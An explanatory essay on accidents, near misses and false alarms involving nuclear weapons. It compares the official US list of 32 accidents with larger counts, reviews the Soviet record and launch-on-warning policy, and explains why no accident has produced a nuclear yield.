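# Accidents and Near Misses with Nuclear Weapons, and What They Show about the Risk of Nuclear War

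## How nuclear weapons could be used by accident

A nuclear weapons accident, which the US military also calls a Broken Arrow, is an unexpected event such as the loss, burning or non-nuclear detonation of a nuclear weapon. Since 1950, bombs have fallen out of aircraft, burned in crashes and sunk into the sea. Warning systems have also produced false alarms, reporting attacks that were not happening. No unintended nuclear explosion is known to have occurred since then, and no false alarm has led to a nuclear war.

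American nuclear weapons accidents are better documented than Soviet ones. The Department of Defense's *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving U.S. Nuclear Weapons 1950-1980* describes 32 accidents. In several, the conventional explosive inside a weapon went off, and one bomb burned and smoldered for about four hours after its aircraft crashed in Florida. Yet the department reported that there had never been "even a partial inadvertent U.S. nuclear detonation". Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, had to rely mostly on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, but was fairly confident that the most serious incidents are now known. They include the loss of three nuclear-armed submarines with 25 nuclear weapons on board.

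People draw opposite conclusions from this. One is that the weapons are under good control, since even crashes and fires have never caused a nuclear explosion. Philipp Bleek, a nonproliferation scholar, gives the official targets in Live Science's *What stops nuclear weapons from accidentally detonating?*. A US weapon in normal storage should have no more than a one in a billion chance of detonating prematurely, and a weapon in a fire or a plane crash no more than one in a million. These are design requirements, and there have been far too few plane crashes to check the second figure.

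The other conclusion is that the world has been lucky. *Broken arrows and near misses*, Arms Control Wonk's collection of blog posts on lost bombs and false alarms, has a subtitle that ends "what they say about luck". A senior safety official at a weapons laboratory also expresses doubt in a history published by the National Security Archive (2022), a research group that obtains government documents. The official states that the risks of an unintended detonation "cannot be zero and cannot ever be really known".

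It is hard to judge between these views without first separating the things that could go wrong, because a bomb exploding in a burning aircraft has very little in common with a president believing a false warning from a faulty computer.

### High explosive, nuclear material and the capsule

A nuclear explosion gets its energy from a chain reaction. An atom of uranium or plutonium splits and releases neutrons, which split more atoms, and dozens of generations of splitting follow in about a millionth of a second. This does not happen while a weapon is in storage because almost all the neutrons escape before they can split anything, according to the Department of Defense's *Basic Nuclear Physics and Weapons Effects* (2020). In most designs, conventional high explosive has to squeeze the nuclear material before a chain reaction can sustain itself.

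So a nuclear weapon has an ordinary bomb inside it, and the ordinary bomb can go off without the nuclear one. A crash or fire that sets off the high explosive may leave a crater and scattered radioactive metal but no nuclear explosion. (Designers now have to meet a formal requirement on this point, one-point safety.)

Early American weapons had a cruder protection. During most operations, crews kept the capsule, an essential piece of the nuclear material, separate from the weapon. Without it, the high explosive could detonate but could not cause a nuclear explosion. In May 1957 a bomb fell out of a B-36 bomber near Kirtland Air Force Base in New Mexico, and its high explosive blew a hole about 25 feet across and 12 feet deep. The capsule was on the aircraft but not in the bomb, and the Department of Defense concluded that a nuclear detonation "was not possible".

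Accidents like this one make the list longer but are little evidence that nuclear weapons are well controlled. If a weapon could not have produced a nuclear explosion, the absence of one is no evidence that its other safety features worked.

Later weapons, known as sealed-pit weapons, keep the nuclear material inside permanently, so their safety depends on switches and barriers instead of on leaving a part out. A history by the former Sandia National Laboratories official William Stevens, published by the National Security Archive, describes years of work on the concern that "severe environmental insults" could make such a weapon detonate.

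### Yield and its units

Yield is the energy an explosion releases, given as the weight of TNT that would release the same energy. A kiloton is 1,000 tons of TNT and a megaton is a million tons. Yields are usually compared with that of the bomb the United States dropped on Hiroshima in August 1945, which was about 15 kilotons. The largest conventional bomb of the Second World War held about 10 tons of TNT, according to *Worldwide Effects of Nuclear War*, so the Hiroshima bomb was about 1,500 times as powerful. The most powerful bomb in the US arsenal, the B83, has a maximum yield of 1.2 megatons, 80 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

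The Department of Defense gives approximate distances for zones of damage in a populated area. In the severe zone, almost every building collapses and 99 percent of people die quickly. The moderate zone has structural damage and many immediate deaths, and the light zone has some deaths and serious injuries.

| Yield | Severe damage | Moderate damage | Light damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | ¼ mile | ½ mile | 1½ miles |
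| 10 kilotons | ½ mile | 1 mile | 3 miles |
| 1 megaton | just over 2 miles | over 4 miles | over 12 miles |

The distance that severe damage reaches grows roughly as the cube root of a weapon's yield. A one-megaton explosion has a thousand times the yield of a one-kiloton explosion, but its severe damage reaches only eight or nine times as far.

An accidental nuclear explosion could be smaller than the one in the top row of the table. The term covers any unintended explosion that gets some of its energy from nuclear reactions, even if it releases only a tiny part of the weapon's design yield. Nuclear weapons have had design yields as low as 10 tons, according to the encyclopedia article *Nuclear weapon*, and a partial failure of a much larger weapon could also release only a few tons. The blast would be like that of a very big conventional bomb, but the explosion would also release radiation.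 The word "partial" in the official American statement is therefore important, because it means that the accidents have not produced even a small nuclear explosion.

### Three routes to disaster

A nuclear weapon could explode by accident, without anyone trying to use it. The accident would involve one weapon, or at most the few aboard one aircraft or in one building, but in a city it could kill tens of thousands of people. It would not by itself be a nuclear war, and Podvig thinks that in most cases it would probably not lead to one. He cites an interview with a Soviet weapons expert, Gennady Khromov, to suggest that Soviet leaders might not have retaliated for a single nuclear explosion on Soviet territory, because they would presumably have taken it for an accident. This is one man's recollection of what leaders might have done, and it has never been tested.

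Someone could also launch a weapon without authority or by mistake, for example if a commander went rogue or a crew misread an order. The size of the attack would depend on what that person or crew controlled. A Minuteman III, the American land-based intercontinental missile, now carries one warhead, but a US ballistic missile submarine carries more than 80 on average. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on strategic forces, each submarine has carried 20 missiles, and 12 operational boats account for around 1,000 warheads.

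Governments have worked hard to prevent accidental and unauthorized launches. Dumbacher's *Who Can Start Nuclear War?* describes past American reforms as attempts to ensure that neither rogue commanders nor mistakes in silos, submarines or bombers could cause a launch. Podvig reports that Soviet designers aimed to make an unauthorized launch about as improbable as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. But Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command quoted in Lewis's *Blair on Hair Trigger Alert* (2007), argued that the actual level of protection "defies precise estimation" because both the command systems and the threats to them are so complex.

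Finally, leaders could order a launch because they wrongly believe they are under attack. This is the kind of accident that could involve thousands of weapons. Codes, locks and safety devices would not stop the order, because it would be genuine and they are designed to let genuine orders through. The target country would then be under real attack and have every reason to retaliate.

A US Department of Defense manual (2014) sets standards for preventing inadvertent launch, deliberate launch without orders, and a nuclear yield in an accident. The standard on deliberate launch does not apply "when directed by competent authority", which includes a president acting on a false alarm.

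An accidental explosion could lead to a mistaken launch, since an explosion during a crisis might look like the start of an attack. But the two risks depend on different things, so they need different evidence. If sixty weapons burned or were battered without a nuclear explosion, that would be some evidence of how the devices inside weapons perform in accidents, but very little evidence of how a president would respond to a warning of attack in the middle of the night.

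The record of accidents and false alarms is not much help in estimating the risk that a leader will start a nuclear war on purpose. Mark Bell, a political scientist, told Live Science that "deliberate but rash use" worries him far more than accidental or unauthorized use, and he may well be right.

### Alert forces and early warning

Alert forces are weapons that crews can launch within minutes of an order. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that nine countries had 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, 4,012 of them deployed with missiles and aircraft. About 2,100 to 2,200 of the deployed warheads were on ballistic missiles at high alert. Nearly all of these were Russian or American, and the rest were French or British. China stores most of its warheads separately from its missiles, but it may have begun to deploy a few, and it is developing an early-warning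 system.

Keeping nuclear weapons ready for use can lead to accidents. Until 1968 the United States kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air, a practice called airborne alert. Most of the aircraft accidents in the official American summaries happened on these flights or while aircraft were transporting weapons. The Air Force ended airborne alert partly because crashes at Palomares in Spain and Thule in Greenland had scattered nuclear material, and partly because the practice was expensive and long-range missiles had made it less necessary. According to Podvig, Soviet bombers never flew patrols with nuclear weapons on board, so the Soviet Union had no accidents like those on American airborne alert flights.

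For missiles, the main concern is speed. NTI's *Building Global Security by Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert* argues that launch-ready forces raise the risk of an accidental or unauthorized launch and also press leaders to decide within minutes of a report of incoming missiles.

Such a report would come from early-warning satellites, whose infrared sensors detect the heat of a missile launch, and from radars, which track missiles in flight. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on nuclear command and communications describes an American practice called "dual phenomenology", which means using two independent sources that work by different physical principles, such as an infrared satellite and a radar.

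This protection depends on the two systems' errors being independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each system gives a false report in one hour out of every 10,000, or about once every 14 months. If the errors are independent, both systems will be wrong in the same hour only once in 100 million hours, which is more than 11,000 years. The calculation no longer holds if the errors have a common cause. For example, a fault in a computer that combines the two streams of data could make both appear to show an attack.

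A warning system that waits for better data will raise fewer false alarms but leave less time to act on a true one. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”*, found this trade-off in a declassified US instruction. For regional, or "theater", warning, the instruction allows possible false warnings in exchange for time to alert.

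### Launch on warning

Launch on warning means firing missiles when warning systems indicate an attack, before any attacking weapon has exploded. A country might do this because missiles in silos are fixed targets, and it may lose them if it waits.

A missile from Russia would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast might take half that. In that time, warning crews have to detect and assess the launch, and military leaders then have to brief the president, who alone can order a nuclear strike. The Congressional Research Service cites estimates that the president would have less than 10 minutes to take in the information, review the options and choose. Its *Defense Primer* (2024) on launch authority cites Blair's estimate that land-based missiles would fire within two minutes of the order and submarines within 15, with no way to reverse it.

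Analysts disagree about how much the United States and Russia depend on launch on warning. Blair argued that both have built their command and warning systems around it, and described the result as "going to war by checklist". Lewis shared his worry about how commanders would perform under such stress, but pointed out that US policy is not to rely on launch on warning. A president has the option, but also has submarines that would probably survive an attack and could fire later.

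According to the Congressional Research Service, critics of prompt launch note that the United States received several false warnings during the Cold War, and that a president who had acted on one within 30 minutes would have started a global nuclear war. Defenders' main reply is that a president can always wait, and would be unlikely to read an ambiguous warning as an all-out attack. This defense is weaker in a crisis, when an attack is easier to believe in and a president could read the same ambiguous warning quite differently.

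Podvig disagrees with Blair's account of the Soviet Union. Soviet planners considered launch on warning in the late 1960s and rejected it, in part because their radars could not detect incoming missiles early enough. They settled on a two-step procedure. In peacetime the system was physically unable to carry out a launch order. If there was an alarm, the leadership could issue a "preliminary command" that enabled the system to carry one out, but the General Staff would then normally wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before any launch order followed. If Podvig is right, a false alarm in Moscow had to pass through more steps before it could start a war than most popular accounts suggest.

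A false alarm in Russia may now more easily lead to a nuclear launch. Russia's 2020 doctrine allows for nuclear use on "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are on their way, and a 2024 revision extends this to a massive launch of aircraft and other air and space weapons. Podvig suspects that the new wording may serve mainly to keep adversaries guessing and that the underlying procedure has changed little. But Russia has the technical ability to launch on warning, and he has no doubt that a real shift toward doing so would make false alarms more dangerous.

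## What counts as an accident, and who keeps the lists

The official American total of 32 accidents depends on a definition that the Department of Defense published with the list in 1981. To count as an accident, an event has to be unexpected, involve nuclear weapons or their components, and lead to at least one of six results:

1. An accidental or unauthorized launch, firing or use of a nuclear-capable weapon system, by US or allied forces, that could create a risk of war. Nothing on the list is of this kind.
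2. A nuclear detonation. There are none of these either.
3. The non-nuclear detonation or burning of a weapon or of a radioactive component. More than half of the listed accidents had this result.
4. Radioactive contamination.
5. The seizure, theft or loss of a weapon or a radioactive component. Jettisoning counts as loss, so a crew that drops a bomb into the sea to save its aircraft has had an accident even if everyone lands safely.
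6. A public hazard, "actual or implied".

The public hazard clause is vague, and some accidents seem to be on the list only because of it. In July 1956 a B-47 bomber slid off a runway at an overseas base and crashed into a storage building containing several nuclear weapons. The bombs did not burn or explode, none went missing, there was no contamination, and the building contained no nuclear capsules.

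An event counts as an accident regardless of how close the weapon came to a nuclear explosion. That suits an emergency team, which needs to know whether something is on fire, leaking or missing, but it makes it harder to work out how often a nuclear explosion nearly happened. In Drollette's *Interview with Eric Schlosser* (2023), Schlosser, a journalist who wrote a history of these accidents called *Command and Control*, says that 16 of the 32 could not really have led to a nuclear detonation, because in some cases the bombs were not fully assembled and in others no nuclear material was involved.

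### Broken Arrows and Bent Spears

The armed forces have code words for reporting trouble with nuclear weapons. *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (1981) reprints the Navy's 1978 definitions. It comes from the Center for Defense Information, a Washington research group with several retired admirals and generals on its staff. Schlosser also lists the code word Empty Quiver, which is not among the Navy's terms.

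| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Nucflash | A possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of nuclear war |
| Broken Arrow | An accident without that risk, such as a fire, a non-nuclear detonation or a release of radioactive material |
| Empty Quiver | The loss, theft or seizure of a weapon |
| Bent Spear | A significant incident that falls short of an accident |
| Dull Sword | Any less important incident |

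The terms overlap. The Navy's scheme classed a missing bomb as a Broken Arrow, but Schlosser's classes it as an Empty Quiver. The term Broken Arrow also covers slightly less than the 1981 definition of an accident, because an accidental launch that might start a war is classed as Nucflash instead. The Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Broken Arrow Accidents* (2016) makes the same distinction. The official list includes no such launch, so the difference has never changed the total.

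The distinction between an accident and an incident matters much more. Weaver, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, describes incidents in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* as fires, crashes and other abnormal situations that did not damage or affect the nuclear weapon. Weaver gives the example of a maintenance crew that went into a Minuteman III silo in Wyoming in 2008 to check a faulty sensor and found that there had been an unnoticed fire five days earlier. A battery charger had leaked hydrogen close to the missile's cables, which had a lot of duct tape on them, and a flammable shotgun case full of ammunition. The fire destroyed the cables but did not damage the warhead, so it counts as an incident and is not one of the 32 accidents.

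### How the list reached 32

The Pentagon released its first list, a "Chronology of Nuclear Accident Statements", in 1968. Maggelet and Oskins (2014), in *How Many Broken Arrows?*, say it contained 17 accidents, although the cross-references in the 1981 list seem to account for only 14. In 1977 the Air Force released summaries of 26 accidents.

In September 1980 a Titan II missile exploded in its silo near Damascus, Arkansas. According to Unredacted (2013), the National Security Archive's blog, the explosion led the Department of Defense to prepare its full list. Researchers from the department and the Department of Energy spent December and January reviewing all the records they could get from the military services and the nuclear weapons program. They applied the definition then in use to every event, including accidents that were 30 years old.

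Their final list had the Air Force's 26 accidents, the Damascus explosion and five more. Two of the five were naval aircraft lost in the Pacific with a nuclear weapon aboard. Another was a bomb jettisoned over water in 1950, and the fourth was an explosion in an Atomic Energy Commission storage building in Texas. The fifth was an event in the Atlantic in the spring of 1968, listed with only the note that "details remain classified". It turned out to be the sinking of the submarine *Scorpion*. Maggelet and Oskins report that the Navy declassified some details in 1993, including the two nuclear torpedoes on board. Most of the growth since 1977 therefore came from looking outside the Air Force's files.

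The department wrote in 1981 that "to the best of our knowledge, this list is complete". It conceded that an accident could be missing because the services had different reporting rules in the early years, but it considered this unlikely.

The dates on the list give some reason to doubt that it is complete. It has five accidents in 1950 and then none until March 1956. Missing records seem a more likely explanation than American crews handling nuclear weapons for over five years without an accident. Maggelet and Oskins, who have published two volumes on these accidents, list several more that may fall in this gap, including one in 1952 in which an aircraft released a bomb by mistake. They do not know where that happened, and they can date some of the other events only to a range of about ten years.

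They also disagree with the department about the Army, which according to the official list has never had an event serious enough to include. Their list includes an accident in April 1960, when the warhead of an Honest John, an Army rocket, fell.

### Hard cases

In 1981, researchers removed two events that the Pentagon had published as accidents in 1968. The first was listed as a Titan I missile that "burned in silo" near Moses Lake, Washington, in March 1963. The researchers found that only a small retrorocket had fired and that neither the missile nor its warhead was damaged. In the second, in January 1966, a nuclear warhead came off a Navy Terrier missile at Mayport, Florida, fell about eight feet and was dented. The researchers reclassified that event as a "significant incident".

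The decision on the Titan is easy to accept, but the one on the Terrier is more debatable, because a rather similar accident stayed on the list. In December 1964 a retrorocket fired on a Minuteman missile in South Dakota, and the section carrying the warhead fell about 75 feet to the floor of the silo. The fall caused considerable damage but no detonation or contamination. The list therefore includes a fall of 75 feet but not one of eight feet, and the published definition does not indicate where the line between them lies.

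Maggelet and Oskins count the Terrier incident as an accident because they use the Pentagon's 1957 definition. It had the same public hazard clause, but a note added that "major mechanical damage to the weapon" counted as a public hazard even without burning, explosion or contamination. Under that rule, dropping a bomb can be an accident if the drop wrecks enough of its internal parts.

The official list also omits four failed launches of Thor missiles in 1962 at Johnston Island in the Pacific, where the United States was testing nuclear weapons at high altitude. The failures were not secret, since the Pentagon told the press about at least two of them at the time and later declassified films and papers on the accidents and the cleanup. Maggelet and Oskins do not know why the list leaves them out. The department may have limited it to "operational weapons", which could exclude weapons on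 their way to a test. That rule would be defensible, but the list's total of 32 is not a complete count of the times Americans have accidentally damaged a nuclear weapon.

In 2007 the Air Force flew six cruise missiles with nuclear warheads from Minot, North Dakota, to Barksdale, Louisiana, without realizing that the warheads were there. The missiles sat unguarded for hours, and the National Security Archive notes that the incident eventually led to a major shakeup of Air Force leadership. Nothing burned, exploded or leaked. The best argument for calling it an accident is that the Air Force had lost the warheads, since nobody responsible for them knew where they were. But they never left Air Force custody, and even Schlosser, a critic of the official list, agrees that it technically was not an accident. Bent Spear would be a better label, though the incident was a much worse failure of control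 than many of the events that do count as accidents.

Schlosser's best example of an omission is a fire at the Lakenheath air base in England in January 1961. When the pilot of an F-100 fighter started the engine, the aircraft dropped its fuel tanks onto the runway by mistake. The fuel caught fire and flames surrounded the hydrogen bomb under the aircraft, but firefighters put them out before the bomb's high explosive could go off. The American and British governments denied that anything had happened.

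The official list includes an almost identical accident from two years earlier. At a base in the Pacific in January 1959, an F-100 also dropped its fuel tanks when someone pressed the starter button, and the fire lasted about seven minutes. The nuclear capsule was nowhere near that aircraft, so a nuclear explosion was impossible. Any reading of the definition that includes the Pacific fire would seem to include the one at Lakenheath.

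Other dangerous events would not count as accidents under any reading, because they did no damage. Schlosser found a document about a rocket-propelled Mark 7 atomic bomb that a crew unloaded from a Navy aircraft in the spring of 1960. The bomb was fully armed, and its X-Unit, the device that sends current to the detonators, was charged. Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, told Schlosser that on a visit to a NATO base the same year, he had watched handlers pull the arming wires out of a Mark 7 as they unloaded it, which started the arming sequence. There would probably be no account of this event if nobody there had understood what they were seeing.

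Accidents that kill people may not count either. The Center for Defense Information mentions a fire in a Titan II silo near Searcy, Arkansas, in August 1965 that killed 53 people, more than any other American missile accident. It is not among the 32, which are accidents to nuclear weapons and their parts.

### Larger counts

There are much higher figures than 32, and they are easy to misuse because they count different things.

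The most often repeated figure is 1,200. *Nuclear Accidents*, from the William J. Perry Project, an education project named after a former US defense secretary, cites a 1970s study that found at least 1,200 American weapons were involved in incidents between 1950 and 1968. This figure counts weapons, not events, and one event can involve several. The B-58 bomber that caught fire in Indiana in 1964 was carrying five, and the additional accidents that Maggelet and Oskins list include two floods that reached more than one bomb. The study also included incidents, most of which would not have met the definition of an accident.

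Schlosser obtained another record under the Freedom of Information Act, a 225-page document of October 1967 from the Defense Atomic Support Agency, the part of the Pentagon that then looked after nuclear weapons. It lists about 1,000 accidents and incidents between July 1957 and March 1967, while the official list has 21 accidents for the same period. Schlosser describes some entries as trivial and others as really serious. He showed the document to Bob Peurifoy and Bill Stevens, whom he calls the two leading safety engineers at Sandia during the Cold War. They had never seen it or heard of many of the events in it.

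The Navy may have had its own long list. The anti-nuclear campaign Proposition One reports 381 Navy accidents and incidents from 1965 to 1977, and attributes the figure to secret documents disclosed in a court case in Hawaii. The official list has only two Navy accidents in those years. The campaign's summary is weaker evidence than the documents themselves would be, but the figure is in line with the Pentagon's own record of about 1,000.

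| Total | Period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1950–1980 | Accidents under the 1981 definition |
| About 66 | 1945–1989 | Accidents under the 1957 definition, by Maggelet and Oskins |
| 381 | 1965–1977 | Navy accidents and incidents |
| About 1,000 | 1957–1967 | Accidents and incidents of all the services |
| At least 1,200 | 1950–1968 | Weapons involved in accidents and incidents |

Schlosser calls the figure of 32 "completely arbitrary," which goes too far. The department published its definition and mostly kept to it. It also listed many accidents that it could have left out because a nuclear explosion was impossible, and Schlosser gives it some credit for this. He is more convincing when he says that the list is no guide to the number of close calls. He thinks there have been hundreds of serious incidents, if not thousands, but that depends on what counts as serious, and a total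 of 1,000 that includes trivial mistakes can't show whether he is right.

The count by Maggelet and Oskins is the most useful correction to the official list because they applied one written definition to hundreds of incident reports. If they are right, the official list includes about half of the accidents that qualify under the Pentagon's original rules.

### The Soviet record

There is no official Soviet or Russian list to correct, and Podvig found virtually no documents on accidents.

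Most of the known accidents happened at sea. Besides the three submarines that sank with 25 nuclear weapons, there were many fires and other accidents in port, though it is often unclear, even for recent ones, whether there were nuclear weapons on board. The ballistic missile submarine *Ekaterinburg* may have been carrying 16 missiles with 64 warheads when it caught fire in a dry dock in December 2011, but Russia has never officially confirmed this.

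The best-described accident took place in September 1977 at Vilyuchinsk, on the Kamchatka peninsula. A crew was loading an R-29 missile, with its nuclear warhead attached, into a submarine. A mistake damaged the fuel tanks, and the missile caught fire and exploded. The warhead landed in the water undamaged, and the navy recovered it.

On land, two UR-100 missiles exploded in their silos in 1967, when the Soviet Union had just started to deploy them. An official account describes these as the only two accidents of their kind. Podvig suggests that better procedures prevented others. Crews attached the warhead only after the missile was in its silo and fueled, so there were few occasions when someone could damage an armed missile. When the military kept some old UR-100s in their silos in the 1970s to see how long they would last, it removed the warheads first.

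Bombers made the greatest difference between the American and Soviet accident records. Most American accidents involved aircraft, while Soviet bombers, as far as anyone knows, took off with nuclear weapons only for nuclear tests. Podvig knows of one landing with a weapon on board, after the military called off a test, and thinks it may have been the only one in Soviet or Russian history.

The Soviet military also kept weapons away from the people who would use them. In the first decade, the industry that built the weapons kept custody of them and stored them in pieces. From 1958 the defense ministry's 12th Main Directorate held them in its own depots, and the early ballistic missiles stood on duty without warheads. Naval crews, however, took custody of their weapons when a ship deployed. The directorate moved weapons between depots mostly by rail. There is no known accident with a short-range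 or other non-strategic weapon, even from around the time of the Soviet collapse, when thousands of them came back from Eastern Europe and the other Soviet republics.

Schlosser is more suspicious and would bet that the Soviet Union had a number of Broken Arrows, because it had so many industrial accidents, such as the 1957 explosion at the Kyshtym nuclear plant. That would be a reasonable guess if we knew nothing else about the country, but Podvig has information suggesting that Soviet weapons spent much less time in the situations where American ones had accidents. Even a careless organization can have few aircraft accidents involving nuclear weapons if it rarely puts them on aircraft. Podvig accepts that some events may have gone unreported, and nobody can say how many without documents.

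### Other nuclear powers

There is even less information about the other nuclear powers. Maggelet and Oskins count no accidents to British weapons and six accidents in the Soviet Union. Their British count excludes American weapons in Britain. The Center for Defense Information identified Lakenheath, in England, as the overseas base where the 1956 storage building crash happened, so that accident and the 1961 fire were at the same airfield.

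France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea do not appear to have published anything comparable to the American list. Schlosser says of the worldwide total that "we have no idea". In March 2022 India accidentally fired a supersonic missile into Pakistan. The National Security Archive describes this as not a nuclear event as such, but the American definition would cover a similar launch if the missile were of a nuclear-capable type and the launch created a risk of war. The launch became public because the missile came down in another country, whereas a fire in an Indian or Pakistani weapons depot could easily stay secret.

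### Secrecy and undercounting

In the United States, the organizations that had the accidents also keep the lists of them. The Pentagon's policy is normally neither to confirm nor deny the presence of nuclear weapons at a particular place. After an accident it may confirm their presence, depending on whether there is a danger to the public or a risk of alarm. According to Unredacted, the 1981 report disclosed some of the 32 accidents for the first time, up to three decades after they happened. The report does not name the overseas bases, for diplomatic reasons. Accidents abroad are the most likely to be missing from the lists, since two governments have a reason to keep quiet about them.

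Secrecy also kept information from people inside the system. Sandia compiled its own summaries of nuclear accidents, and a National Nuclear Security Administration letter about a 2015 document request names versions from 1966, 1968 and 1971. Even so, two of Sandia's most senior safety engineers did not know about many of the events in the Pentagon's record. Podvig writes that separate parts of the Soviet nuclear complex also had little chance to learn from each other's mistakes.

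Changing definitions make it hard to see a trend. If the rule about mechanical damage is removed, fewer events count as accidents, even if crews drop just as many bombs. *DoD nuclear mishaps*, Reese's government reprint of the list for a course on the medical effects of nuclear weapons, leaves the contamination clause out of the definition. As of May 2023, the official list had no accident after 1980. This probably reflects safer practices, above all the end of airborne alert, but Maggelet and Oskins count a 1989 leak of radioactive tritium at the Pantex weapons plant in Texas as an accident.

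Nearly all these biases lead to an undercount, which has mixed implications for how dangerous the weapons were. If there were really ten times as many dangerous accidents as are known, that would suggest crews handled the weapons less safely than the record shows. But the weapons would also have come through ten times as many accidents without a nuclear explosion, which would be evidence that a crash or fire was less likely to cause one.

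The count of zero accidental nuclear explosions is more reliable than any of the totals for accidents, because a government can deny a fire on an airfield but could not have hidden a large nuclear explosion. A very small one would be easier to hide, particularly at sea or on a remote base, and the evidence that none has happened is mainly the word of the governments that own the weapons.

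## What exploded and what was released

From a distance, a very small accidental nuclear explosion could look like a large conventional explosion. The term "low-yield" adds to the confusion because people use it for three different things.

An explosion in a nuclear weapons accident can involve only the weapon's high explosive. Such a blast has no nuclear yield, but it may kill people nearby and scatter radioactive metal.

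It can also mean a partial nuclear yield, or fizzle, in which a chain reaction starts but the weapon blows itself apart before much of the material has split. A fizzle may release less energy than a gram of TNT, or as much as hundreds of tons of it.

"Low yield" can also mean the full yield of a weapon designed to be small. A guest on a podcast of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, describes a low-yield submarine warhead of about 6.5 kilotons, which is over 40 percent of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests, July 1945 through September 1992* (2015) uses "low" even more broadly. For tests up to 1963, its "low" range covers everything below 20 kilotons, which would include the Hiroshima bomb.

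All the explosions in the known accidents were of high explosives. The Department of Defense ruled out "even a partial" nuclear detonation and reported that the explosions in its summaries "involved conventional high explosives (HE) only". Thorn and Westervelt (1987), in *Hydronuclear Experiments*, a history of safety work at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, went slightly further and wrote that no accident had released any nuclear energy.

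Both statements come from inside the American nuclear weapons program, but there is a physical reason to believe them. A chain reaction leaves fission products, radioactive fragments of split atoms that high explosive can't make. Survey teams looked for radioactivity after several of the accidents, and Spanish and Danish representatives monitored the two largest cleanups. They would almost certainly have detected a yield of hundreds of tons, though they might have missed one of a few grams.

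### What happened to the weapons

The totals below come from sorting the department's 32 summaries by what happened to the weapons. Some accidents appear in more than one row.

| Outcome | Accidents | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear yield | 0 | |
| High explosive detonated | 10 | Off British Columbia, Lebanon (Ohio), Fairfield-Suisun (California) and over water, all 1950; Kirtland and Homestead, 1957; Florence and Dyess, 1958; Medina, 1963; Palomares, 1966 |
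| Weapon or components burned | 10 | Manzano, 1950; Homestead, 1957; an overseas base and Chennault, 1958; Barksdale and Hardinsburg, 1959; McGuire, 1960; Bunker Hill, 1964; Wright-Patterson, 1965; Thule, 1968 |
| Contamination | 9 | An overseas base and Chennault, 1958; Barksdale, 1959; McGuire, 1960; Medina, 1963; Bunker Hill, 1964; Wright-Patterson, 1965; Palomares, 1966; Thule, 1968 |
| Weapon, capsule or part never recovered | 7 | Mediterranean, 1956; Atlantic, 1957; Savannah, 1958; Pacific, 1959 and 1965; Goldsboro (part of one bomb), 1961; Atlantic (*Scorpion*), 1968 |
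| None of these | 6 | An overseas base, 1956; a Pacific base, 1959; Yuba City, 1961; Cumberland and Ellsworth, 1964; Damascus, 1980 |

Some of these classifications are debatable. At Fairfield-Suisun, the aircraft burned for 12 to 15 minutes before the bomb's high explosive went off, so the accident could also go in the row for burning. At Kirtland, surveyors found slight radioactivity at the lip of the crater and none beyond it, which the table does not count as contamination. The summary for Dyess mentions only that crews recovered nuclear materials near the crash site.

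In 14 of the accidents, a nuclear explosion was impossible because the weapon and its capsule of nuclear material were not together. Thirteen involved weapons without a live capsule in place. In the other, a bomber vanished over the Mediterranean with two capsules and no weapon. There was no complete weapon at Medina or Wright-Patterson either, which brings the total to 16, the same as Schlosser's.

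Of the ten high-explosive detonations, seven were in bombs without a capsule, and the one at Medina involved only explosive components. The other two were at Dyess, where the high explosive in one bomb detonated, and Palomares, where it detonated in two. The official summary of Thule mentions only fire, but the high explosive in the four bombs there detonated as well. The whole American list therefore includes only six or seven weapons whose high explosive detonated when the nuclear material was, or may have been, inside.

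### The size of the explosions

The bomb that fell near Kirtland in 1957 was a Mark 17. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, it weighed 42,000 pounds and had a design yield of ten megatons. Its high explosive made a crater 25 feet wide, threw fragments up to a mile and killed a cow. By the cube-root rule, a ten-megaton explosion would have caused severe damage out to about five miles, far enough to reach the Kirtland control tower, four and a half miles from the crater.

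The Dyess explosion left a wider but shallower crater, 35 feet across and six feet deep. At Florence, South Carolina, a crew accidentally dropped a bomb from 15,000 feet, and its high explosive detonated, damaging property and injuring several people.

By far the largest explosion on the list happened in November 1963, when about 123,000 pounds (about 60 tons) of high explosive blew up in an Atomic Energy Commission storage building at Medina Base in Texas. The explosive came from obsolete weapons that the commission was taking apart. The yield of the Hiroshima bomb was roughly 250 times as large. Three employees had minor injuries, and nuclear components elsewhere in the building caused only a little contamination.

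The Medina explosion was more powerful than many partial nuclear detonations would be, so one cannot tell from the size of a blast alone whether it was nuclear.

### One-point safety

In an implosion weapon, high explosive surrounds the nuclear material. Reese explains that detonators on the surface of the explosive have to fire at the same moment so that the shock wave squeezes the material evenly. A crash or a fire would normally set off the explosive in one place. The shock would then come from one side and tend to break the weapon apart before much of a chain reaction could develop.

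A weapon is one-point safe if it gives almost no nuclear yield when its high explosive detonates at any single point. The official American standard allows at most a one-in-a-million chance that such a detonation will produce a nuclear yield greater than the equivalent of four pounds of TNT. Four pounds is much less than the weight of the high explosive itself. Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website, describes a 218-pound warhead from the 1950s with about 100 pounds of high explosive.

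One-point safety is separate from the target of one in a million for a weapon in a fire or plane crash. The Department of Defense's *The Nuclear Weapons Handbook 2020 [Revised]* (2020) attributes that target to a system of safety features, including switches that keep stray electricity away from the detonators. One-point safety covers the case in which a fire or hard impact sets off the high explosive anyway, and it depends entirely on the shape and amount of the nuclear material.

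If the explosive in an implosion weapon detonates at a single point, the uneven compression makes a nuclear yield smaller and less likely, but some early designs still produced one. Reese is therefore too confident in calling one-point safety a built-in feature that an implosion weapon has "by its very nature".

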